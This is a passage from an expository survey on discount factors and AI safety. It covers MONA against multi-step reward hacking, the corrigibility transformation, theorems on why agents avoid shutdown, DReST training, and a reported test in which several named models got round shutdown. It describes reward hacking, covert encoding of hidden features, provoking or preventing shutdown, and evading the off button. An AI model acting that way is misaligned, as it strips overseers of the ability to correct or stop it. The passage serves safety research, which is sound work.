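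In the running example with γ = 0.9, the exact approval for the first step is 8.1 and the agent needs more than 6, so the overseer can underestimate by about a quarter before the agent goes back to the default. For an agent with γ* = 0.5, the bonuses could be a third too small, because that agent also gave some weight to the later reward.

However, approval that perfectly matched the patient agent's true values would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. If the reward is flawed, those values include the gains from every hack that the reward allows. MONA works because the overseer's estimate leaves out gains that the overseer doesn't foresee or wouldn't endorse.

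Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from the agent's summary, and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent still optimised only one step, but it soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because the fixed copy responded to tone.

They therefore rank methods of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In one of the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. They expect the best choice will often be a prediction of how useful the action is, made without seeing what the agent does next. A prediction market is riskier. In the loan task, traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high score, and the approval would then reward the hack.

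Filan says the danger arises when an overseer foresees the gain from a hack but not the bad means of getting it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the gain won't reward the hack, and neither will one who understands the hack fully. The overseer might have only this partial knowledge if the agent proposes to hand part of the task to another optimising program whose methods the overseer can't predict. Lindner thinks such partial knowledge is unlikely when a person imagines the consequences, but agrees that it could occur with a prediction market.

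### What myopic training does not prevent

MONA has no effect on hacks that need only one action. In the coding task, an agent can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output, and some agents did so despite the length penalty. A chatbot that flatters its user also earns its reward within a single reply. Since approval is part of the current score, the agent can gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. The argument for MONA is that people can check one step more easily than a long plan.

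Myopic training may also fail to produce a system that reasons myopically. Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, written with a co-author, imagines a button that gives an agent 1 now and costs it 10 in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. But suppose it believes that its earlier selves reason exactly as it does. If it presses, they probably pressed too, and it has already lost 10. If it refrains, they probably refrained, which leaves it 9 better off than if they had all pressed. An agent that isn't sure which episode it is in may also refrain, in case the cost falls on itself. And a goal can be limited to the present and still be the wrong one, such as "never press the button". (Whether trained systems pursue reward at all is a separate question.)

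### The cost in performance

Almost by definition, an agent trained with MONA earns less of the measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. This did no harm in the coding task because the measured reward was flawed, but where the reward is accurate, the agent does worse at the task. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a move that looked like a blunder to top players at first. An overseer who thought so would have given it low approval, and the agent would not have learned to play it.

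Filan doubts that this move is a good example, because Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they had seen it. He thinks some opening moves that Go programs discovered are better examples, because people see their point only after seeing several more moves of the game. Lindner expects that MONA could still produce systems well above human level, because people can recognise a good research proposal that they would not have thought of. Filan suggests measuring this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

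In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' hacks. But they advised against full-horizon training for any system whose reward includes a monitor's verdict, unless its developers can tolerate hidden reasoning.

### How long is a step?

How myopic an agent is depends on what counts as a step. In MONA's coding task, a step was a whole response of up to 4,096 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model writes one at a time. Setting γ = 0 removed the incentive to plan across responses, but not the incentive to plan within one.

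Other discount factors for language-model agents also mean little unless the length of a step is specified. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten responses away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight if each response counts as a step. If each token counts as a step, a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps about 0.004 per cent.

Longer steps let the agent do more before anyone scores it, while shorter ones require more judgements from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as the agent couldn't do unacceptable damage within it. Scoring every step does not by itself prevent hacking. The ordinary agents in the coding and loan tasks also received a score after each step, but they learned to hack because later scores counted towards earlier actions.

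### The corrigibility transformation

In MONA, an overseer forecasts future value, which limits what the agent can learn. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses the agent's own forecasts instead. It also has a different aim, which is to make the agent's goal corrigible, meaning that the goal gives the agent no reason to avoid shutdown or changes to that goal when the request comes through proper channels.

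The transformation takes a reward function and a discount factor and produces a new reward function for an agent with γ = 0. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 faces the running example, but choosing the alternative now carries a 50 per cent chance of a shutdown request before it collects the 10. The agent can disable the off switch at the start, which reduces its reward by 1. Taking the alternative and obeying any request is worth 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.05, the default is worth 6, and taking the alternative with the switch disabled is worth 8.1 − 1 = 7.1, so the agent disables the switch.

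Hudson first makes the agent myopic and sets the reward for each action equal to its predicted long-run value, as in the transfer formula at γ* = 0. The three rewards are then 4.05, 6 and 7.1, so the agent still disables the switch, but now for the immediate reward.

The next change is to let the agent refuse requests at no cost, as part of each choice of action. Taking the alternative and refusing is worth the full 8.1, so the agent no longer gains by paying to disable the switch. Finally, each action earns the value it would have if the agent refused, whether or not it does refuse, plus a bonus δ if it accepts:

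| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Default, accept requests | 6 | 6 + δ |
| Alternative, disable the switch, accept requests | 7.1 | 7.1 + δ |
| Alternative, refuse requests | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Alternative, accept requests | 4.05 | 8.1 + δ |

The agent now takes the alternative and accepts shutdown. It would lose the 10 if it were shut down, but at γ = 0 this loss doesn't affect its choice. If no request comes, it acts as the original agent would if nobody could shut it down. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. The reward depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so the trainer can give it before the agent carries out the action. The agent therefore cannot increase the reward by altering its own goal or beliefs.

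Unlike MONA, the transformation does not remove multi-step hacks. The predicted values come from the original reward, so they include whatever the agent could gain by exploiting that reward's flaws. The transformation instead protects against these hacks by letting people correct the agent once they notice.

Hudson tested the method with small neural networks on two grids. On the first, the agent received a reward of 32 for reaching a goal, but had to cross two tiles that each shut it down 90 per cent of the time. It could disable either tile by pressing a button. One tile represented a proper shutdown request, which the agent could also refuse without penalty, and the other an improper one, which it was supposed to disable. With both tiles active, 57 of 64 agents trained with the transformation accepted the proper shutdown, about as many as the 90 per cent rate allows. No more than 6 of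 64 did so under ordinary training, even with an extra reward of 2 or 128 for accepting. When agents had no option to refuse and only the proper tile was active, 51 of 64 avoided the request by pressing the button that disabled the tile.

The agent collected fruit on the second grid, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Agents trained with the transformation accepted an update in 95 to 98 per cent of test episodes, compared with about 5 per cent under ordinary training. A large reward for accepting worked nearly as well when fruit was plentiful (96 per cent) but less well when it was scarce (74 per cent).

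The method needs a predicted value for each action, but developers usually train language models by policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Hudson proposes adding an output to the network that predicts these values. The algorithm samples several actions, averages their predicted values using the policy's own probabilities as weights, and makes an action more likely if its value is above the average. With a language model, an estimate of the situation's value before and after each response could serve the same purpose. The network still has to learn what happens when it refuses a request, so developers would have to let it refuse some requests during training. Hudson leaves tests on language models to future work.

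## An agent that can be shut down

Hudson's corrigibility transformation works only on a myopic agent. An agent that plans ahead for itself loses future reward when people switch it off. Its discount factor determines how much it loses, which other states can give it a reason to stay on, and how large a reward the designer must offer it for shutting down.

### States that compete with shutdown

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studies an agent that has finished training and enters a state it has never visited. One action shuts the agent down, after which it receives the reward of a shutdown state once and nothing more. Every other action keeps it running. No reward is negative.

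Suppose this agent's rewards make shutdown its best choice, and we then swap the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state, which the agent can reach and then keep returning to. Krakovna and Kramar prove that the agent will then avoid shutdown if the recurrent state's discounted visit count is above 1. This count adds up the agent's expected visits to the state, weighting a visit at step t by γ^(t−1), so a visit on the next step counts in full.

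To prove this, let V be the visit count, S the reward for shutdown and r the reward of the recurrent state. Both options start one step away, so the discount for that step cancels. Shutting down is then worth S, and heading for the recurrent state is worth at least rV. If the agent prefers shutdown, S is at least rV, and since V is above 1, S is larger than r. After the swap, shutting down is worth r and heading for the recurrent state is worth at least SV, which is more than r.

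Suppose the agent has γ = 0.9 and can reach a state at step 3 and stay there forever, with no other rewards on the way. The visit count is 0.81/0.1 = 8.1. If shutdown has a reward of 10 and the other state has a reward of 1, the agent compares 10 with 8.1 and shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, it compares 1 with 81 and stays on. At γ = 0.5 the count is 0.5, and the swap may not change the agent's choice. With rewards of 10 and 6, the agent compares 10 with 3 before the swap and 6 with 5 afterwards, so it shuts down both times.

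If the agent reaches a state at step k and then occupies it forever, the count is

γ^(k−1)/(1−γ).

This is above 1 only if the state is close enough:

| Discount factor γ | Visit count if reached on the next step | Latest step at which the count is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |

The last column uses the distance limit for capped rewards, with 1/(1−γ) in place of M/G. Greater patience raises this limit both by making distant rewards count for more and by making repeated rewards add up to more. The limit also grows faster than the horizon.

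A state that the agent can revisit only occasionally has to be closer. At γ = 0.9, a state first reached at step 5 has a count just above 1 if the agent can return every 10 steps, and just below 1 if it can return only every 11. If the agent can reach a state on the very next step and return to it at least once, the count exceeds 1 at any γ above 0. For a myopic agent, the count never exceeds 1.

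All this depends on the agent receiving the reward for shutdown only once. In the models of Turner and colleagues, an agent that has shut down stays in the shutdown state and collects that state's reward at every step. The shutdown state then has a visit count of 1/(1−γ), the highest any state can have, and a single swap does not necessarily change the agent's choice. An agent may still be more likely to stay on, but only because staying on gives it more states to choose from.

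### Why most goals favour staying on

Krakovna and Kramar use the swap to estimate how likely a trained agent is to avoid shutdown. Training limits which goals the agent can have learned, but usually leaves several possibilities. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. The agent's behavior in training fit two goals: getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

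Krakovna and Kramar define an agent's training-compatible goals as all the reward functions that fit its behaviour in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them at random. Rewards in states that the agent never visited don't affect how well a goal fits, so a training-compatible goal remains training-compatible if we swap the rewards of two unvisited states.

Suppose that n recurrent states have visit counts above 1. Each goal that favours shutdown can then be turned into n goals that favour staying on, by swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of the n states. No two swaps produce the same goal, because the state that received the shutdown reward now has the highest reward of the group, which identifies the swap to undo. So at least n goals avoid shutdown for each one that accepts it, and the share that avoids it is at least n/(n+1).

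The discount factor determines n. For example, suppose an agent in a one-way corridor of 1,000 rooms can stop in any room for good, and room k is k steps away. At γ = 0.5 only the first room qualifies, so the theorem guarantees that at least half of the goals avoid shutdown. At γ = 0.9 the first 22 rooms qualify and the guaranteed share is 96 per cent. At γ = 0.99 it is 99.8 per cent.

Turner illustrates the same effect with a smaller example. The agent can go to a state with candy and stay there, or go to a waiting state and then move on to a chocolate bar or a friend it can hug, where it stays. Each of the four states has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the reward of its final state at every step it stays there. When γ is close to 0, the agent only compares the rewards of the candy and the waiting state, so waiting is best for half of all possible rewards. When γ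 is close to 1, almost all of the value comes from the final state. Waiting is then best for 2/3 of possible rewards, because two of the three final states can only be reached through the waiting state.

The shares in between are easy to work out. The candy's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that waiting beats it equals the average reward per step from waiting, with each step weighted by the discount. The waiting state averages 1/2 and the better of the two states behind it averages 2/3, which gives

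(1−γ) · 1/2 + γ · 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

The share of goals that favour waiting is 58 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 65 per cent at γ = 0.9. With n final states behind the waiting state, the share approaches n/(n+1) as γ approaches 1, the same fraction as in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. If shutdown replaces the candy, the goals that favour waiting are those for which the agent avoids being switched off.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind their result and would like to see them relaxed. They assume that the agent has learned a goal at random from those compatible with its training, and that there are finitely many states and actions. They also assume that the discount factor is high enough and that the agent cannot return from the new state to any state it saw in training. The result depends heavily on the further assumption that no reward is negative. If each step of running had a reward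 of −1, a more patient agent would be more inclined to shut down, because it would give more weight to future losses.

### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

A designer who knows the agent's rewards can calculate how large a reward would make it shut down, without counting goals. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, continuing is worth 1/(1−γ) to it, so a single reward for shutting down must exceed 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If no reward can be larger than 10, the designer can get only agents with γ below 0.9 to shut down.

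An agent offered a sufficient reward for shutting down would shut down at once and never do any work. The designer has to attach a condition to the reward, for example that a person has asked for shutdown, and the agent may be unsure whether the condition holds. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, worked out a sufficient reward for this case. In his design, an AI system works inside a simulated world and should shut down when it suspects that people outside are influencing that world.

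Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to the condition, and R the reward for shutting down, which it receives only if the condition holds. Its ordinary work earns at most 1 per step, which the calculation counts only if the condition is false. Shutting down now is worth pR. The best case for delay is that the agent will learn the truth on the next step. If the condition holds, it can still shut down then, for a reward now worth γR. If the condition is false, it has avoided a mistake and can go on to earn as much as 1/(1−γ). Delay is therefore worth at most

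pγR + (1−p)/(1−γ).

The agent is sure to shut down now if pR is larger than this, which rearranges to

R > ((1−p)/p)/(1−γ)².

At p = 1/2 the first fraction is 1, and the reward must exceed 4 at γ = 0.5, 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. If the agent still earns 1 per step from its work while the condition holds, the designer must add another 1/(1−γ), which raises these thresholds to 6, 110 and 10,100.

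One factor of 1/(1−γ) is the value of the work that the agent would lose by shutting down after a false alarm. The other arises because a patient agent loses little by waiting. Waiting one step loses it a fraction 1−γ of the reward, which is half at γ = 0.5 but only 1 per cent at γ = 0.99. The reward has to be large enough for that fraction to outweigh the value of the work at risk.

A deadline removes the second factor. If the offer lapses unless the agent shuts down immediately, delay is worth only (1−p)/(1−γ), and the reward at p = 1/2 must exceed 2, 10 or 100, depending on γ. At γ = 0.99, the deadline reduces the required reward by a factor of 100. The deadline works only if the agent believes that the offer won't be renewed.

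A large reward also makes the agent shut down when it shouldn't. Armstrong therefore adds a second threshold, q, below which the agent must never shut down. In the worst case for this requirement, the agent expects to learn nothing more and its work pays as little as it ever does. If the work pays nearly the same at every step, a suitable reward exists when

((1−p)/p) / ((1−q)/q) < 1−γ.

If p = 1/2, q must be below 1/3 when γ = 0.5, below 1/11 when γ = 0.9 and below 1/101 when γ = 0.99. The designer of the most patient agent (γ = 0.99) can guarantee shutdown when the probability is above 50 per cent and continued work when it is below about 1 per cent, but cannot guarantee either in between.

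The gap is smaller if the designer requires the agent to shut down only after its estimate has stayed above p for n steps, because γ^n then replaces γ in the condition. At γ = 0.99 and n = 100, the lower threshold can be as high as 39 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

The reward creates another danger if the agent can affect whether it receives a shutdown request. At γ = 0.99, a lifetime of work is worth 100 and a shutdown request might bring more than 10,000, so the agent has a reason to provoke one, perhaps by misbehaving. Lowering the reward enough to remove that incentive would give the agent a reason to prevent the request instead.

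### Patience and the shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) argues that this dilemma is hard to escape. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His Third Theorem connects the last two requirements through the agent's patience.

The theorem describes each possible course of events by a list of numbers, one for each step, which measure how far the agent achieves its goals at that step. If someone presses the button, the list ends there. The agent's preferences must meet four conditions:

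- Option Set Independence: its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- Pareto Indifference: it is indifferent between two courses of events with the same numbers at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- Completeness: given any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.

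Suppose that, in a course of events without shutdown, the agent would give up an amount e at an early step to gain ke at a later one, and would refuse an extra e early on if that meant losing le later. Thornley calls this pair of preferences Patience. According to the theorem, such an agent would give up e at the early step to influence whether the button is pressed at the later one. It would do this either to avoid shutdown and receive the extra ke, or to be shut down instead of losing le.

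The proof compares the original course with one that is the same until shutdown at the later step. By Completeness, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. If it likes the original at least as much, then by Transitivity it must prefer the first trade to shutdown, even though that trade starts with a sacrifice of e. If it likes shutdown at least as much, then, again by Transitivity, it must prefer shutdown to the second trade, even though that trade starts with an extra e.

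For an exponential discounter with d steps between the two dates, the trades require k and l to exceed 1/γ^d, the same multiplier as in the price rule. This threshold falls as γ rises, so the agent will sacrifice more for a given later gain. It will therefore give up more now to influence whether it is shut down.

Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. He suggests that, to be of much use, it should at least prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it is also indifferent between being shut down at the second step and being shut down after a second step in which it finds nothing, it would give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent shutdown at the second and find 101. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 only just meets this standard, because it values 101 facts at the second step as much as 50.5 at the first. For the same 101 facts,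 an agent with γ = 0.9 would give up 90 at the first step, and one with γ = 0.99 would give up 99.

Thornley concludes that patience makes an agent more useful but also more willing to interfere with its shutdown button. He expects that a myopic agent would seem to people to be flailing wildly. Agents trained with MONA are a partial exception, because they get their foresight from an overseer.

Designers might instead train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts they could be confident in the result. If they punish the agent for blocking someone's path to the button, it may learn only to avoid that method. It could still persuade people not to press the button, build a decoy or get another agent to help. The dislike might also be too weak when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity. Patience makes both problems worse, because a patient agent will give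 up more to find a method that its training didn't cover.

He sees more promise in giving up Completeness. Suppose a fact-finding agent has either a short run or a long one, finds 0 to 5 facts in it, and always prefers more facts in a run of a given length. If it were indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it would have to prefer a short run with 4 to that long run. With complete preferences, the agent can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of short and long runs. In the rest, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

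### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between any short run and any long one, however many facts it finds in each, and still prefer more facts among runs of the same length. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) propose training agents to have such preferences. They say an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

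The training method DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", discounts reward for repetition rather than delay. The agent plays many short games in the same environment, and each game can end early or late. If the agent has often chosen a late ending, it gets less reward for choosing one again. It cannot tell one game from the next, so it cannot alternate between the two lengths. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as it can in a game of that length.

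In game number i, a coin of value c gives a reward of

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier games of the length the agent has chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a game of that length. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the agent has played 8 long games and 2 short ones. In the next game, the multiplier for a long game is 0.9³ = 0.73, and for a short one it is 0.9⁻³ = 1.37. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the total reward over more than one game chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible given the length.

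The method was tested on a small grid, where the game ended after 4 steps unless the agent pressed a button that added 4 more. The agent could reach a coin worth 2 in the short game, but could reach a coin worth 3 only in the long game. Ten agents trained with DReST and ten with ordinary rewards, all with γ = 0.95. The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then took the most valuable coin they could reach in the game they were in.

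The researchers scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for one that chooses both equally often. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 and the ordinary agents 0.20. The researchers scored usefulness as the share of the available coin value that an agent collected, given the length of its game. The DReST agents scored slightly lower, at 0.90 against 0.94, and learned about as fast as the ordinary agents.

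The formula requires the designer to know m, which would be difficult outside a toy environment. In another test, the researchers left m out and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

Choosing at random between long and short games isn't the same as accepting shutdown. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to obey would be dangerous. Thornley and colleagues argue that agents trained to choose game lengths at random would not resist shutdown at random, because resisting in the real world uses resources and only changes the probability of a longer run. An agent content to decide by coin toss has no reason to spend resources on biasing the toss. They call their argument somewhat speculative, and it depends on advanced agents treating uncertain outcomes sensibly.

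If the argument holds, DReST avoids the trade-off between patience and shutdown. The agent doesn't compare runs of different lengths, but it can still discount by γ within a run of a given length, so it can be as patient about its work as the designer likes.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and to language models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also gave four language models a new kind of test, in which a model could pay to influence when it would be shut down. Compared with ordinary training, DReST training reduced the share of answers in which the model paid by 5 to 20 percentage points in all four. The reduction was 17 to 27 points when influencing shutdown had little expected benefit. This is the first evidence that training on random choice reduces paid interference, though it falls well short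 of eliminating it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality reduces how much an agent collects. The usefulness score compares an agent only with others whose game has the same length, so it doesn't measure what the agent loses by choosing a short game. In the grid experiment, an ordinary agent collects about 3 per game and a DReST agent about 2.5. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be about 100 and 51, and both agents could still have perfect usefulness scores. The gap grows without limit as the larger coin's value increases.

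Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The difference matters most when an agent should extend its own run, for instance to finish a repair. A designer who wants that behaviour has to accept an agent that cares how long it runs, which the training was meant to prevent.

### Do trained agents pursue rewards?

The theorems about shutdown assume that an agent acts as if it were maximising some reward function, or at least has orderly preferences. Turner, whose work Krakovna and Kramar build on, denies that this describes trained neural networks well. In his view, rewards strengthen or weaken parts of the network during training. Nothing guarantees that the network will end up with a reward function of its own and maximise it.

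Turner points to a network trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 area of squares in the top-right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network tended to steer the mouse to that corner and sometimes to the cheese. Turner had predicted this from the idea that networks learn motivations tied to whatever accompanied reward in training. A goal drawn at random from the training-compatible set would hardly ever produce this behaviour, because the set includes every possible pattern of rewards for the new mazes, and most of these have nothing to do with cheese or corners.

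Krakovna replied that she meant her result to apply to standard reinforcement learning, not language models. She agreed that learning a random compatible goal is a strong assumption, but said she didn't mean that the network must contain an explicit reward function. Motivations like those Turner describes could count as goals in a broader sense, and she would expect them to lead to some power-seeking too. She argued that the set of compatible goals is too broad for us to predict most of what an agent will do in a new situation, but that we can still predict it will tend to avoid shutdown.

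One defender of the theorem added that an agent only has to behave as if it had a reward function, whatever is inside the network. Turner answered that people can nearly always find such a function after seeing the behaviour, so finding one shows little. He still expects many capable agents to seek power, but doesn't think this argument establishes it.

The mouse and the CoinRun agent are both evidence against the random-draw assumption. Both networks generalised wrongly, but towards something that had accompanied reward in training. To predict whether an agent will accept shutdown, it is therefore more useful to know what accompanied shutdown in training than how many states the agent could reach.

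Thorstad makes a similar objection to the random draw. He imagines an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then finds an unattended albino snake. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, its training has taught it nothing about this case, and a goal that favours theft is as likely as one that favours walking away. He argues that modern AI systems don't behave like that because they learn general features, such as what counts as theft. They could likewise learn to honour shutdown requests. He agrees that developers should include such requests in training.

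In a second paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues fail to support the claim that AI systems are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity. Showing that agents avoid shutdown is not enough, since an agent could want to stay on to help people. This gap matters for arguments about catastrophe, but it matters less to a designer who only wants the off switch to work, because even a helpful agent may resist shutdown.

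His next objection is to the counting of states. Suppose the designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorems imply that most goals favour entering it, so the shutdown problem would be easy to solve. If a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike, we can learn little from the number of states, and the original argument that agents avoid a lone shutdown state is no longer persuasive either.

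Thorstad also questions what follows from swapping rewards. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and other outcomes at 2 or less will shut down, even if most rearrangements of those numbers would make it stay on. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. He compares the agent to a person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reversed values are just as easy to write down, but that doesn't mean the person's upbringing was likely to produce them.

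These criticisms concern which goals an agent is likely to have. They don't affect the calculations of how much reward is needed to change the behaviour of an agent that maximises known discounted rewards, such as a program that plans from a reward function its designers wrote.

Thorstad challenges Thornley's theorems differently, because they don't rely on goals being drawn at random. He notes that a dog may prefer eating something foul to leaving it, and still drop it when told to. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running but also prefer to obey a request to stop. The request is also evidence that continuing could do harm, which lowers the value of continuing. This reply works only if the agent cares about people's wishes or about the harm they are warning of. Thornley wants a reliable off switch because training may fail to produce such an agent.

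Direct tests on language models give mixed results. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models released in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent or less in the two OpenAI models, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. The models had been told to finish a task, so the high initial rates may reflect conflicting instructions more than a wish to keep running.

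## Paying on a limited budget: at once or later

The rewards for accepting shutdown only had to change a single choice. Designers more often want an agent to follow a whole policy, and they have a limited amount to spend on it. For example, an employer who wants ten years of honest work can pay for honesty each year or promise one large bonus at the end. Which is cheaper depends on how patient the employee is and how much they would forfeit for a single lapse.

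### The cheapest rewards for a chosen policy

In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) call this problem policy teaching. Their examples include a teacher who wants a student to form good study habits. The designer knows the agent's MDP, including its rewards R and discount factor γ, and chooses a target policy π. The designer then looks for the cheapest non-negative added rewards Δ(s) that make π the agent's best policy.

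Under the target policy, the value of each state is

V(s) = R(s) + Δ(s) + γ · E[V(s') after π(s)].

The agent follows π if, in every state, the target action leads to a better next state on average than any other action a does:

E[V(s') after π(s)] ≥ E[V(s') after a] + ε.

The reward in s does not affect this condition, because the agent collects it whichever action it takes. The small margin ε rules out ties.

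Once π and γ are fixed, both conditions are linear in the unknown quantities. If the designer's spending is also linear in them, the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even when it is large. If γ were unknown too, it would multiply the unknown values, and the problem would no longer be linear.

In the running example at γ = 0.5, the default leads by 3.5. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the rewards added to the three states of the alternative path. The only condition is

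x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₃ > 3.5,

which is the price rule for several rewards at once. The best solution depends on how the designer measures spending. Zhang and Parkes discount it at the agent's own γ, so the timing makes no difference to the cost. A designer who counts the plain total x₁ + x₂ + x₃ should put everything on the first state. If no single reward can exceed 3, the cheapest solution is 3 on the first state and just over 1 on the second.

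Suppose, as before, that the agent can leave the path after the first step and collect 6. Staying is worth only 5 to it, which adds the condition x₂ + 0.5x₃ > 1. The smallest plain total is just over 4, with 3 on the first state and 1 on the second, compared with 7.6 for transferring the patient agent's behaviour. Just over 7 on the second state alone would also meet both conditions, because the agent gives up that reward if it leaves at either fork, and deferred pay relies on the same effect.

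Rewards on states cannot produce every policy. Zhang and Parkes give the example of two states in which the agent can either stay or move. No state rewards make the agent strictly prefer staying in both, because it would rather be in whichever state is worth more. Rewards on actions solve this.

### Choosing the policy as well

A designer may have no particular policy in mind and want the most useful behaviour the budget can buy. In a companion paper, *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), Zhang and Parkes prove that this version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time.

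The proof turns the problem into packing a knapsack. The agent passes a series of items and can take or leave each one. Taking an item costs the agent something and benefits the designer, who has to cover the cost of every item she wants the agent to take. Suppose the budget is 10, and three items cost 6, 5 and 5 and are worth 8, 5 and 5 to the designer. The first item is the best value for money, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others. The best choice is to buy the other two, which are worth 10 together. With many items, the number of possible combinations becomes enormous.

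Timing does not add to this difficulty, because Zhang and Parkes again discount spending at the agent's own γ. They solve the problem with a mixed integer programme, which adds a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state, and report that their method can solve problems with 20 states and 5 actions.

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) limits the sum of all the bonuses on offer, including those the agent never collects. The agent plans over a fixed number of steps without discounting. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's favourite route is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the designer, a second is worth 7 and 3.5, and a third is worth 6 and 5. A budget of 1 is enough to move the agent to the second route, and a budget of 2 is enough to move it to the third. A tiny change in the bonuses can therefore make a large difference to the designer,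 which is one reason standard optimisation methods fail on this problem.

This problem is also NP-hard, but Ben-Porat and colleagues found fast methods for two kinds of environment. If the possible futures form a tree, in which only one path leads to each state, the designer can do at least as well as the optimum by going slightly over budget. This method uses the fact that an efficient bonus leaves the agent exactly as well off as it would be without one. If nothing happens by chance and all rewards are multiples of some fixed unit, their algorithm finds the exact optimum.

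If the agent discounted future rewards, a budget that caps the undiscounted sum of bonuses would favour paying them early. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a leader who makes separate side payments to several followers with different rewards and discount factors. Such a leader could pay the impatient followers early and the patient ones late.

### How far ahead the agent looks

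*Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) studies an agent that considers only the current step. In one example, a landlord pays a tenant's heating bill and offers the tenant money to set the thermostat lower. The offer only has to cover how much more the tenant values the default setting than the lower one. If that difference is 5 per day, the landlord must offer just over 5 each day.

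*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) calls the same idea the cost compensation principle. Under this principle, the least the principal can pay for an action is what the action costs the agent. Paying exactly this works only if an indifferent agent does as the principal wishes. Otherwise the principal has to pay slightly more.

Savas, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives*, extend the calculation to an agent that plans N steps ahead. The agent gives full weight to every reward within those N steps and none to later ones. It carries out its plan, then makes another. Before each plan, the designer announces the payments on offer for the next N steps. The least the designer must pay for an action, which they call the cost of control, is

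(value of the agent's best option) − (value of the desired action),

plus a tiny amount to break the tie. Both values count only the steps left in the current plan.

In the running example, an agent that plans one or two steps ahead compares 6 with 0, so the designer must pay it just over 6. An agent that plans three steps ahead sees the 10 and needs no payment. If the agent instead discounts future rewards, the required payment falls gradually as the discount factor γ rises.

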